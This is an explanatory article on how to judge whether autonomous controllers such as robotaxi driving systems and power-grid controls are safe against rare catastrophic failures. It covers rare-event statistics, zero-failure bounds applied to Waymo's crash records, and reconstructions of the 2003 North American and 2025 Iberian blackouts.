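# Evaluating autonomous controllers on rare catastrophic failures that operating records barely contain

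## Why operating records say little about the worst failures

A controller is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them without waiting for a person. Examples include the software that drives a robotaxi and the regulator that holds the local voltage steady at a power-station generator. A controller can run for years without meeting the conditions under which it would fail disastrously. Its operating record then contains almost nothing about those conditions, however many miles or hours it covers. Regulators, manufacturers and grid operators still have to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. They draw on statistics, simulation and accident investigation, and each method uses some kind of model to fill the gap in the record. The central question is when confidence about rare failures is justified and when it only reflects the model's assumptions.

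### Driving systems and grid controls

A driving system uses sensor readings to work out what surrounds the car (perception), predicts what other road users will do, plans a path, and steers and brakes to follow it. Some manufacturers build these stages as separate modules, while others train a single neural network "end to end", from sensor input to driving command. Commercial robotaxi services in the United States and China now run on driving systems, as Song, Nouri and colleagues note in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review conducted with 21 practitioners at a car maker. There is a good case for testing the whole system at once, whatever its internal design. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues treat the driving system as a black box because flaws in complex systems routinely arise where components meet,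 and testing each component alone would miss them.

The power grid has many controllers. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a set of slides from an industry group, sorts them by speed. Automatic devices such as voltage regulators respond within seconds when a measurement crosses a threshold. Slower controls rebalance the system over minutes, often with human operators changing generator settings or switching equipment in and out. Protection relays, which disconnect equipment in trouble, can act in under a tenth of a second. Researchers are training experimental agents to make some of the operators' slower decisions. Anyone who evaluates such an agent has to include the other controls and the operators, because their responses determine what its mistakes lead to.

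### Enough electricity to follow the failures

Alternating-current grids carry two kinds of power. Active power, or real power, turns motors and heats toasters. Reactive power sustains the electric and magnetic fields inside motors, transformers and lines, and it holds up the voltage. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, borrows an analogy in which three people move a heavy ball across a slope. Two push it forward while the third stops it from rolling downhill. The third person adds no forward motion, but the ball would not get across without them. Reactive power is also hard to transmit over long distances, so generators or other equipment close to the demand must supply it.

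Voltage has to stay within a band. A shortage of reactive power makes it fall, and the fall can worsen the shortage because the motors in air conditioners draw even more reactive power at low voltage, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains. In extreme cases the voltage collapses. Too much reactive power pushes the voltage up until it exceeds what the insulation can withstand and dangerous arcs form. Most generators therefore have an automatic voltage regulator, which raises or lowers their reactive output.

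A relay protects a power line by measuring its current and voltage. When a tree touches the line, current rises sharply and voltage drops, and the relay trips the line by opening its circuit breakers. The most common type of relay divides voltage by current and trips the line if the result stays too low for too long. A heavily overloaded line in a region of sagging voltage also produces a low result. The relay then disconnects a line that has no fault, and that line's power shifts onto its neighbours, which moves their readings towards the tripping point. A cascade, a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely, can spread this way.

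The standard defence is to plan for contingencies, meaning the loss of one or more grid components. A grid is N-1 secure if it can survive the loss of any single component. After a loss, operators generally have at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive the next one. According to FERC, most areas also run with a margin for two or more simultaneous losses, for instance where one lightning strike could take out two lines on a shared structure.

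The blackout that began in Ohio on 14 August 2003 shows how little a good operating record can reveal. At 3:05 that afternoon, the system could have withstood any one of more than 800 contingencies, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Demand in the area of the local utility, FirstEnergy, peaked that day at 12,165 megawatts, below the 13,299 its operators had once managed. Three of the four high-voltage lines whose loss led to the collapse had gone two and a half years without a sustained outage. At about 4:05, the last of the four tripped on overload, with no fault on it. Within about seven minutes, the cascade had shut down more than 508 generating units and cut power across an area where about 50 million people lived.

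The Task Force found clear evidence that the Cleveland-Akron area was highly vulnerable to voltage instability, and it blamed FirstEnergy for not doing the planning studies that would have exposed the danger beforehand. But those studies use models. Neither the log of line outages nor the N-1 check would have exposed the danger. The N-1 check covers one loss at a time and relies on operators to notice each loss and readjust, but that afternoon FirstEnergy's control-room alarms had failed and several lines went out of service within an hour.

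### Can it fail, how often, and how badly?

Evaluators need terms to describe conditions that a controller has not yet met. A scenario is a specific course of conditions used to test a controller, such as the movements of the surrounding cars over half a minute or a sequence of line outages on a hot afternoon. The base distribution is the probability distribution of the conditions that the controller will meet in use, and its tail contains the rare, extreme values, such as the hottest afternoon or the most reckless driver. A failure mode is a distinct way of failing that arises under its own kind of conditions. For example, voltage collapse and excessive voltage are different failure modes of the same grid, and evidence about the first may be useless for assessing the second.

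O'Kelly and colleagues put these pieces into a single formula:

$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big)$$

Here $P_0$ is the base distribution and $X$ is a scenario drawn from it. The function $f$ gives each scenario a safety score, and a scenario counts as dangerous if its score is below the threshold $\gamma$. In the paper, the score is the shortest time to collision during the scenario. A car closing at 10 metres per second on another car 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of two seconds.

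No controller could pass a test that required it to be safe in every scenario, because other drivers can cause crashes that no driving policy could avoid. Excluding the crashes for which the controller is blameless doesn't fix the test, because blame can be hard to assign. O'Kelly and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind. Whether that was correct depends on who was near the junction and on how the rules are worded. They also acknowledge that the alternative, the probability $p_\gamma$, is meaningful only to the extent that $P_0$ can be estimated.

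It is easy to confuse whether a controller can fail with how often it fails and how bad the failure is. One physically possible scenario in which it fails is enough to show that it can. Its failure rate depends on the combined probability of all such scenarios, so a search that finds a thousand simulated crashes may not improve the estimate of that rate. Severity depends on what happens after the failure, and time to collision is a poor guide to it because it doesn't distinguish a scraped bumper from a crash involving a full bus.

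An operating record can omit the failure mode that accounts for most of the expected damage. Suppose a grid controller has a minor failure mode that occurs about once a year and does 1 unit of damage, and a major one that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and does 1,000 units. The expected damage per year is 1 unit from the minor mode and 10 from the major one. A ten-year record will contain around ten minor failures, but the chance that it contains no major ones is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. An evaluator who worked only from a record without major failures would spend the repair budget on the minor mode.

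### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) named the problem that when the events of interest are rare enough, most of the available data contain very little information about them. The older "curse of dimensionality" concerns the number of variables. Covering $d$ variables with a grid of test points at spacing $\epsilon$ takes about $(1/\epsilon)^d$ points, so ten variables at a spacing of one tenth take ten billion. Driving has both problems, because dangerous events are rare and are scattered among far too many combinations of weather, roads and human behaviour to test one by one.

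Liu and Feng apply the argument to training. For each example in a batch, the training software computes a gradient, the small change to the neural network's parameters that would improve its score on that example. It then applies the average of these changes. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that are safety-critical, and suppose that the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average because uneventful driving provides no information about avoiding crashes. Setting those gradients to zero would then leave the expected average unchanged but greatly reduce its variance. Liu and Feng prove that keeping them makes the variance at least $1/\rho$ times as large, or at least a million times if $\rho = 10^{-6}$. The proof assumes that the size of a gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical, which they expect to be roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters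 are still random.

They then describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, provided that the variance from critical examples alone does not shrink as fast. Under their own assumption about gradient size, it does shrink that fast, so the problem is better described as a vanishing signal. If a single gradient has typical size $s$, the critical examples contribute at most $\rho s$ to the average, while a batch of $n$ examples leaves noise of about $s/\sqrt{n}$. The noise falls to the level of the signal only when $n$ reaches $1/\rho^2$, a trillion examples for $\rho = 10^{-6}$. Setting the ordinary gradients to zero lowers the requirement to $1/\rho$, a million examples, because one still has to draw that many to expect a single critical one.

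What counts as critical is a matter of judgment. In their earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng point out that a network learning to avoid crashes needs data on near misses as well as crashes. The uneventful first minute before a crash may contain nothing useful.

The imbalance hurts perception and prediction too. Liu and Feng write that non-critical driving cases often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, whereas existing methods for imbalanced data handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. Bai, Yang and colleagues found in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024) that existing predictors of danger tend either to be too cautious or to overlook critical events. This is unsurprising, because if one moment in a million is critical, an alarm that catches every critical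 moment and misfires on only 0.1% of the others still raises about a thousand false alarms for each true one.

The simplest way to test a controller is Monte Carlo testing, in which the evaluator draws scenarios at random from the base distribution and counts failures. According to O'Kelly and colleagues, estimating a failure probability $p$ with relative error $\epsilon$ (the standard error divided by the true value) takes roughly $1/(p\epsilon^2)$ scenarios. For a relative error of 10%, the evaluator has to observe about 100 failures, whatever $p$ is. At one failure per million scenarios, that takes 100 million scenarios, and if engineers then make the controller ten times safer, it takes a billion. Liu and Feng see the same effect in training, where every improvement in safety makes the data needed for the next improvement rarer.

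Liu and Feng themselves raise an objection. People learn to drive in under a hundred hours, so competence in rare situations evidently doesn't require experience of many of them, and Liu and Feng hope that models with better general reasoning will manage the same. That may well help whoever builds the controller, but it helps the evaluator less, because the evaluator still needs evidence that the system generalises to conditions it has never met. Liu and Feng wrote in 2024 that no highly automated vehicle of this kind was commercially available. Robotaxis have since become available, but the testing problem remains. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that their open questions included how to handle an infinite space of scenarios and how to argue that testing is complete.

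### Rare events and absent ones

We have assumed so far that the base distribution does not change. If it doesn't, a longer record helps in principle, because an event with a 1% chance each year has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a century. But some failures are missing from the record because the conditions that produce them did not exist when it was made, and more data from the same conditions would not reveal them.

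Grids change in this way as their power sources change. FERC describes how rooftop and other local solar power in California reduces midday demand for other plants, which must then increase their output by about 13,000 megawatts in three hours after sunset. Solar and wind plants also connect through power electronics, and because of how their controls work, one fault is more likely to disconnect many of them together. Decades of records from a grid of large steam turbines contain little about either condition. The blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the first in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. With autonomous cars, the controller itself changes. One of the practitioners' questions in Song and colleagues' review was how to reuse safety evidence when the manufacturer keeps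 retraining the software and updating cars remotely, since miles driven with last year's version don't directly measure the safety of the current one.

Records from other operators help only in part. The engineer Keith Bell remarks in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), that one or two major power outages happen somewhere in the world each year on average. That is enough to show that large blackouts are a normal hazard of running grids, but their causes differ too much for the count to give the probability of one failure mode on one grid. An evaluator whose record contains no failures also cannot tell from the record alone whether the failure is rare or its conditions have only just arisen, because that requires knowing what has changed.

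The evaluator therefore starts by stating the safety claim precisely and calculating how much of it the record can support. The next step is to reconstruct past disasters in enough detail to show which conditions mattered, and then to construct scenarios more extreme than any on record. The evaluator then searches for scenarios in which the controller fails, estimates how probable those failures are, and checks both the simulator and the estimate before deciding whether to deploy the controller and under what limits.

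## Stating the safety claim and computing what the record supports

### Writing a testable claim

A testable safety claim specifies a failure event, the conditions it covers, a target rate and a confidence level. "Robotaxis are safer than human drivers" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that, with 95% confidence, the controller has fatal crashes at a rate below 1.25 per 100 million miles when it drives without a human on the surface streets of its present service areas. The target is the average for American drivers, about one death per 80 million miles according to Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

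The choice of failure event can change the answer. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had been involved in two fatal crashes by January 2026. The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, after an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* does not blame the Waymo. In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, then fell into the path of another car. A count of all fatal crashes includes both, but a count of those the controller caused might include neither. Counting every fatal crash is more cautious, because the operator can't exclude cases by arguing that the controller was not at fault.

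Even that count leaves out some relevant crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's published comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, and nothing did here. The rule is reasonable because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. But it excludes some of the consequences of stopping in the wrong place, which is a typical robotaxi mistake.

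The conditions in a safety claim need the same care. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow, so it can't support a claim about freeways or blizzards.

95% confidence means that a controller whose true failure rate was no better than the target would produce a record this good at most one time in twenty. The probability that the claim is true need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Bayesian methods combine that prior plausibility with the record.

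### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and each failure is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through one mile without failing is about $1-\lambda$, and its chance of getting through $n$ miles is $(1-\lambda)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-\lambda n}$ when $\lambda$ is small. If the $n$ miles do pass without a failure, the evaluator can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely:

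$$e^{-\lambda n} \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Exposure can be measured in years instead of miles. A grid controller that has run for ten years without a voltage collapse has a collapse rate of at most 0.3 per year, so its record is compatible with a collapse about every three years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this bound in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. That rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by it gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that its fleet now covers more than 4 million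 miles a week, and at that pace it would need about sixteen months.

The zero-failure test rejects many good controllers. A controller exactly twice as safe as the target would average 1.5 deaths over those 275 million miles. Its chance of having none is $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, so it would fail the test nearly four times out of five.

A record with failures in it can still support a claim, but it takes more miles. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. (Each number is the mean of a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, that would produce that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time.) If the rule allows for failures in this way, then after about 840 million miles the controller that is twice as safe as average American drivers would have a somewhat better than even chance of being shown to be safer than they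 are. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that clear comparisons would take around 2 billion miles.

### What Waymo's miles say about deaths

Through March 2026, Waymo reported 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.36 per 100 million miles, above the American average of 1.25. By the end of June, Waymo had reached 271.3 million miles. With no fatal crashes over that distance, the bound would have been 1.10, below the average.

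The record isn't clean, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. It groups them with serious injuries. For that combined category it reports 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%, which works out at about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. So the fatal count through June is two, or three at most, unless a further case is missing because Waymo could not get the police report in time. Two fatal crashes give an estimate of 0.74 per 100 million miles with an upper bound of 2.3. Three give 1.1 and 2.9. Neither result supports the claim. (A later death in Dallas, which CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported in August, falls outside both the period and the five areas.)

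Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, drew the opposite conclusion from a shorter record. He pointed out to Zipper that two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles is a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million. Nine months more driving reversed the comparison, because two crashes in 271 million miles is one per 136 million. Neither comparison means much, since at the American average we would expect 1.6 deaths over the shorter distance and 3.4 over the longer one, and a count of two would be unremarkable in both cases.

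The fleet's record and the national figure also use different units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so it gives the second rate. The national figure counts deaths, and it includes freeways, where Waymo did little of this driving.

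Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a better match in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, humans driving Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo were no safer than those drivers, it would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The fatality record therefore favours Waymo but doesn't quite reach the usual standard, and the comparison uses human data that are a few years old and don't cover Atlanta, one of the five areas.

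### Why serious injuries are more informative

The strength of such a comparison depends on the number of failures that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table lists four outcomes through June 2026. The first three rows are derived from the differences and percentages that Waymo published, and the last uses the human rate from Teoh and colleagues. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's count and treat the human rate as known.

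| Crashes involving | Expected at human rate | Waymo's count | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer (79% to 85% fewer) |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer (77% to 85% fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer (85% to 99% fewer) |
| Death | 6 | 2 | 67% fewer (96% fewer to 21% more) |

Through March, the estimated reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death was 94%, based on about 3 crashes against 50 expected, with an interval of 82% to 99%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because there were so few crashes, but luck can't plausibly explain a difference this large. When only six crashes are expected, luck is still a plausible explanation.

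The serious-injury result can stand in for deaths only if robotaxis and human drivers have a similar ratio of deaths to serious injuries, and there is too little data to confirm that they do. Among human drivers, about one in ten of these severe crashes is fatal. For Waymo it may be two out of three, if its count includes both known deaths. Two deaths are too few to show that the ratios differ, and nobody has held Waymo directly responsible for either. Still, a failure mode that is very rare but always fatal would barely show up in a serious-injury count.

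### How solid is the human benchmark?

The human crash rates in the table are modeled estimates. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. Because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury". It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably biases those two comparisons slightly against Waymo.

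These choices have large effects. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of the difference. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area.

The IIHS study is valuable because it reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It used the incident reports that US regulators require from driverless-car companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Excluding those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash left 736. The researchers then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive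 sensors and no company name. Only 159 incidents met this test, and 64 of them involved a driverless Waymo.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo had no fatal crashes in this period, but at the human rate only 1.1 would be expected over 50 million miles, and there would be none a third of the time by chance. The study is also not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. No other company publishes enough mileage for a comparison, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that current data collection could not keep track of a large expansion.

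Henry Liu, co-author of the "curse of rarity" papers, raised one of the critics' stronger objections when he told Zipper that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the human data only partly corrects for this, because the data still include fast main roads. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

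Koopman objects that about half of Waymo's California mileage is driven with nobody in the car, so there are fewer people to hurt. The IIHS data support him, since 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty and their crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. The serious-injury result would hold even if the expected count were halved from 58 to 29, which is still far above the observed 3. Halving the six expected fatal crashes, however, would leave little basis for comparing deaths.

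Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) objects that San Francisco had 26 traffic deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, despite its robotaxis. These counts are weak evidence about the controller because chance alone moves a yearly count of that size by about five, and the total also depends on whether robotaxi trips replace human driving or add to it.

### Software updates and new cities

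The bound is valid only if the failure rate is constant, but Waymo changes its software often. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad release could make the cars dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall over cars that drove past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update was the cause. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that separating them would weaken the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it tests each new release separately.

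How much a reset would weaken the evidence depends on the failure event. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles between April and June 2026. If only those miles counted, a record with no fatal crashes would show only that the fatal-crash rate is below 5.9 per 100 million miles, a bound more than twice the human rate. To show a rate below the human one, the same software would have to cover about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take about eight months at that pace. The same quarter is more informative about serious injuries. The March and June figures both imply a total of about three serious-injury crashes, so Waymo seems to have added none in a quarter when human drivers would have had about ten. Late police reports could change that, but the result suggests that an evaluator could check each quarter's software against serious injuries.

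Part of the record also stops applying when the cars enter a new city. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta than human drivers would have. But at the human rate, only 1.9 such crashes would be expected over the 8.6 million miles driven there, and there would be a 15% chance of seeing none. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles in Atlanta without such a crash to show that it beats the human rate. Experience from Phoenix and Los Angeles is surely some evidence about Atlanta, but how much weight to give it depends on a judgment about how similar the cities are, which the mileage can't settle. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a human in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that it was testing a new vehicle. Denver gets snow, and the five-city record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

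### When the whole fleet fails at once

The bound also assumes that failures are independent. A thousand robotaxis share the same software and support staff, and on a bad day they share the same conditions, so their miles are then closer to one test than to a thousand.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it had understood the junction. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Cars stopped in junctions and in moving lanes, and some robotaxis blocked others.

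By then police officers were directing traffic, and the city was advising people to stay at home. Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in batches. It later gave the fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures.

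Waymo's explanation is plausible but leaves questions open. Before Waymo published its account, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered whether the cars had instead lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. He also suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate well beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

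An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this kind of failure begins. Suppose 30 remote workers each need two minutes per request, so together they can handle 15 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 6 a minute and hardly ever wait. In a power cut they send 25 a minute, and the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 20 minutes. If the power then returns and requests fall back to 6 a minute, the workers need another 33 minutes to clear the queue. If the power cut had been half as large, with 12.5 requests a minute, the workers would have kept up and nobody would have noticed a problem.

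In practice, a waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, while blocked streets make each case take longer, which speeds it up. But the threshold still exists, and it explains why experience gave so little warning. Waymo says that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Those successes were evidence about how a car handles a dark signal, but not about what happens when requests exceed the capacity to answer them.

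Similar trouble occurred on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, some for so long that they had to be towed. Many people nearby had lost mobile service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026) that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once in any case. Other operators face the same risk. In early April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles two months earlier.

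A stalled car that blocks a fire engine may do great harm without touching anything, and almost none of that harm appears in a table of crashes per mile. An evaluator who cares about such events needs a separate claim with its own unit, for instance that in a power cut covering at least a quarter of the service area, no car blocks a lane for more than five minutes. Each exposure is then a large power cut, and there are very few of them. If a fleet comes through $k$ of them without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of failing in the next one is $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. That bound is 95% after one success and still 26% after ten, and getting it down to 5% takes 59. No city will have that many large power cuts, so the evaluator has to learn more from the few disasters that have already happened.

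## Reconstructing past disasters and changing one condition at a time

A blackout adds only one failure to a grid's operating history, but it leaves records of thousands of voltage readings, relay operations and operators' decisions. Evaluators can use these to work out how the failure happened and which conditions it depended on. In counterfactual testing, they build a model that reproduces the disaster, change one condition and run the model again. If the disaster no longer happens, it depended on that condition, at least in the model.

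### From recordings to a model

The evaluator first puts all the measurements on one clock and establishes the order of events, then builds a model of the system and checks it against the recorded voltages, power flows and trips. Only after this check does the evaluator remove conditions one at a time. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, followed a similar order when it investigated the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. Its expert panel published the facts that October and its analysis of the causes the following March. The factual report alone drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

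Small clock errors matter because cascades are fast. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, lists six groups of plants that dropped out within 650 milliseconds shortly before the collapse, two of them 27 milliseconds apart. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) reports that the Spanish government's committee timed the first large trip, near Granada, at 12:32:57.140. A relay recording from the transmission substation there is stamped 12:32:57.237. The two times may mark different moments, and a tenth of a second makes no difference for this trip because no other large one occurred within 19 seconds of it. In the later burst, the same discrepancy could make an effect appear to come before its cause.

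Some of the measurements needed for a reconstruction don't exist. Red Eléctrica had no high-speed recordings from two substations near Badajoz, so it estimated the voltage at one from slower control-room readings and at the other from a neighbouring substation. It could identify 834 megawatts of generation lost in that burst, but the fall in the grid's frequency implied a loss of about 1,150 megawatts. ENTSO-E's later figure was 928 megawatts.

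### How the voltage ran away in Spain

Just after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the Iberian grid about once every 1.6 seconds. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes this to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. At 12:19 a slower swing began between Iberia and eastern Europe, repeating about once every five seconds. Operators damped both swings by reconnecting power lines and reducing exports. The swings had pulled voltages down, so operators disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

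These measures stopped the swings but left the grid with too much reactive power. A line at voltage $V$ carrying current $I$ supplies a net amount of roughly

$$Q = BV^2 - XI^2$$

where $B$ and $X$ are constants of the line. Reconnecting lines adds more of the first term. Cutting exports reduces the current and therefore the second term, so the voltage rises.

Most of Spain's wind and solar plants could not counter the rise because they ran at a fixed power factor. They absorbed reactive power in proportion to their active output, whatever the voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large plants of this kind reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. At a power factor of 0.98, as Albustami and Taha (2026), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate, that takes away $\tan(\arccos 0.98) \times 500$, or about 100 megavars, of absorption. (The megavar is to reactive power what the megawatt is to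 active power.)

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reconstructs how the grid collapsed. At 12:32:57 an overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off plants that had been generating 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The local voltage rose from 418 to 424 kilovolts. At 12:33:16 the grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and a second later it lost 928 megawatts across five provinces. After each trip, less reactive power was being absorbed and the lines were more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic defences disconnected customers to rebalance supply and demand, but this raised the voltage again. Five seconds later the grid had collapsed.

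The Granada relay tripped even though the transmission voltage was below Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts. It measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, which depends on the transformer's ratio. The transmission side was at 418 kilovolts, 4.5% above the nominal 400. If the ratio added another 5.5%, the relay would have measured a voltage about 10% above nominal, a common tripping point. Operators who monitor only the transmission side would not notice the overvoltage.

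ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause. Some conventional plants, which were supposed to regulate voltage, did not absorb reactive power as the rules required. Operators had to connect reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was in service. Many plants had protection settings unsuited to the grid's needs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the voltage margin was also thin, because Spain let the voltage reach 435 kilovolts but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

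In the panel's counterfactual simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe. The inertia result was useful because, as UKERC notes, some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia.

### A reconstruction on a 2,000-bus grid

Albustami and Taha, engineers at Vanderbilt University, tested whether the same mechanism could bring down another large grid. They used an artificial grid with 2,000 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect, and they state that it is not a model of the Iberian system. In 57 simulations of their first version and its variants, up to four plants tripped, but the area under study never separated from the rest of the grid or shed load.

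To get a collapse, they made ten groups of changes. The area now had 26 renewable plants at fixed power factor and only 12 conventional units running. Its links to the rest of the grid had 15 times their original impedance, which made them much weaker, and extra equipment supplied 1,600 megavars. The conventional units drifted back to their original reactive output instead of following the voltage. Rooftop solar supplied 15% of the power used at each load. Most of these changes imitate conditions the panel found in Spain, but the rooftop share and the exact weakness of the links are assumptions.

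In the main run, renewable output falls by 708 megawatts over 48 seconds. The first plant trips after 15.2 seconds, and 14 more trip within the next two seconds, taking the loss to 2,870 megawatts. At 19.2 seconds, the area is so far out of step with the rest of the grid that protection cuts the links between them. Load shedding then drives the voltage at the plants to as much as 31% above nominal, and the remaining plants trip.

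Albustami and Taha then changed one condition at a time and ran each case for up to 100 seconds. The table gives the main run and seven of their fifteen variations.

| Condition changed | First plant trips | Plants tripped before separation (of 26) | Area separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 15.2 s | 16 | 19.2 s |
| Renewable output does not fall | never | 0 | never |
| Renewable plants control voltage | never | 0 | never |
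| Tripped plants go on absorbing reactive power | 15.2 s | 6 | 55.1 s |
| No added reactive surplus | 22.9 s | 4 | 40.2 s |
| No overvoltage relays at the plants | never | 0 | 84.2 s |
| Conventional units regulate voltage normally | 19.7 s | 17 | 21.9 s |
| Most exposed plant starts 4% below its tripping point, not 1% | 79.5 s | 1 | 81.7 s |

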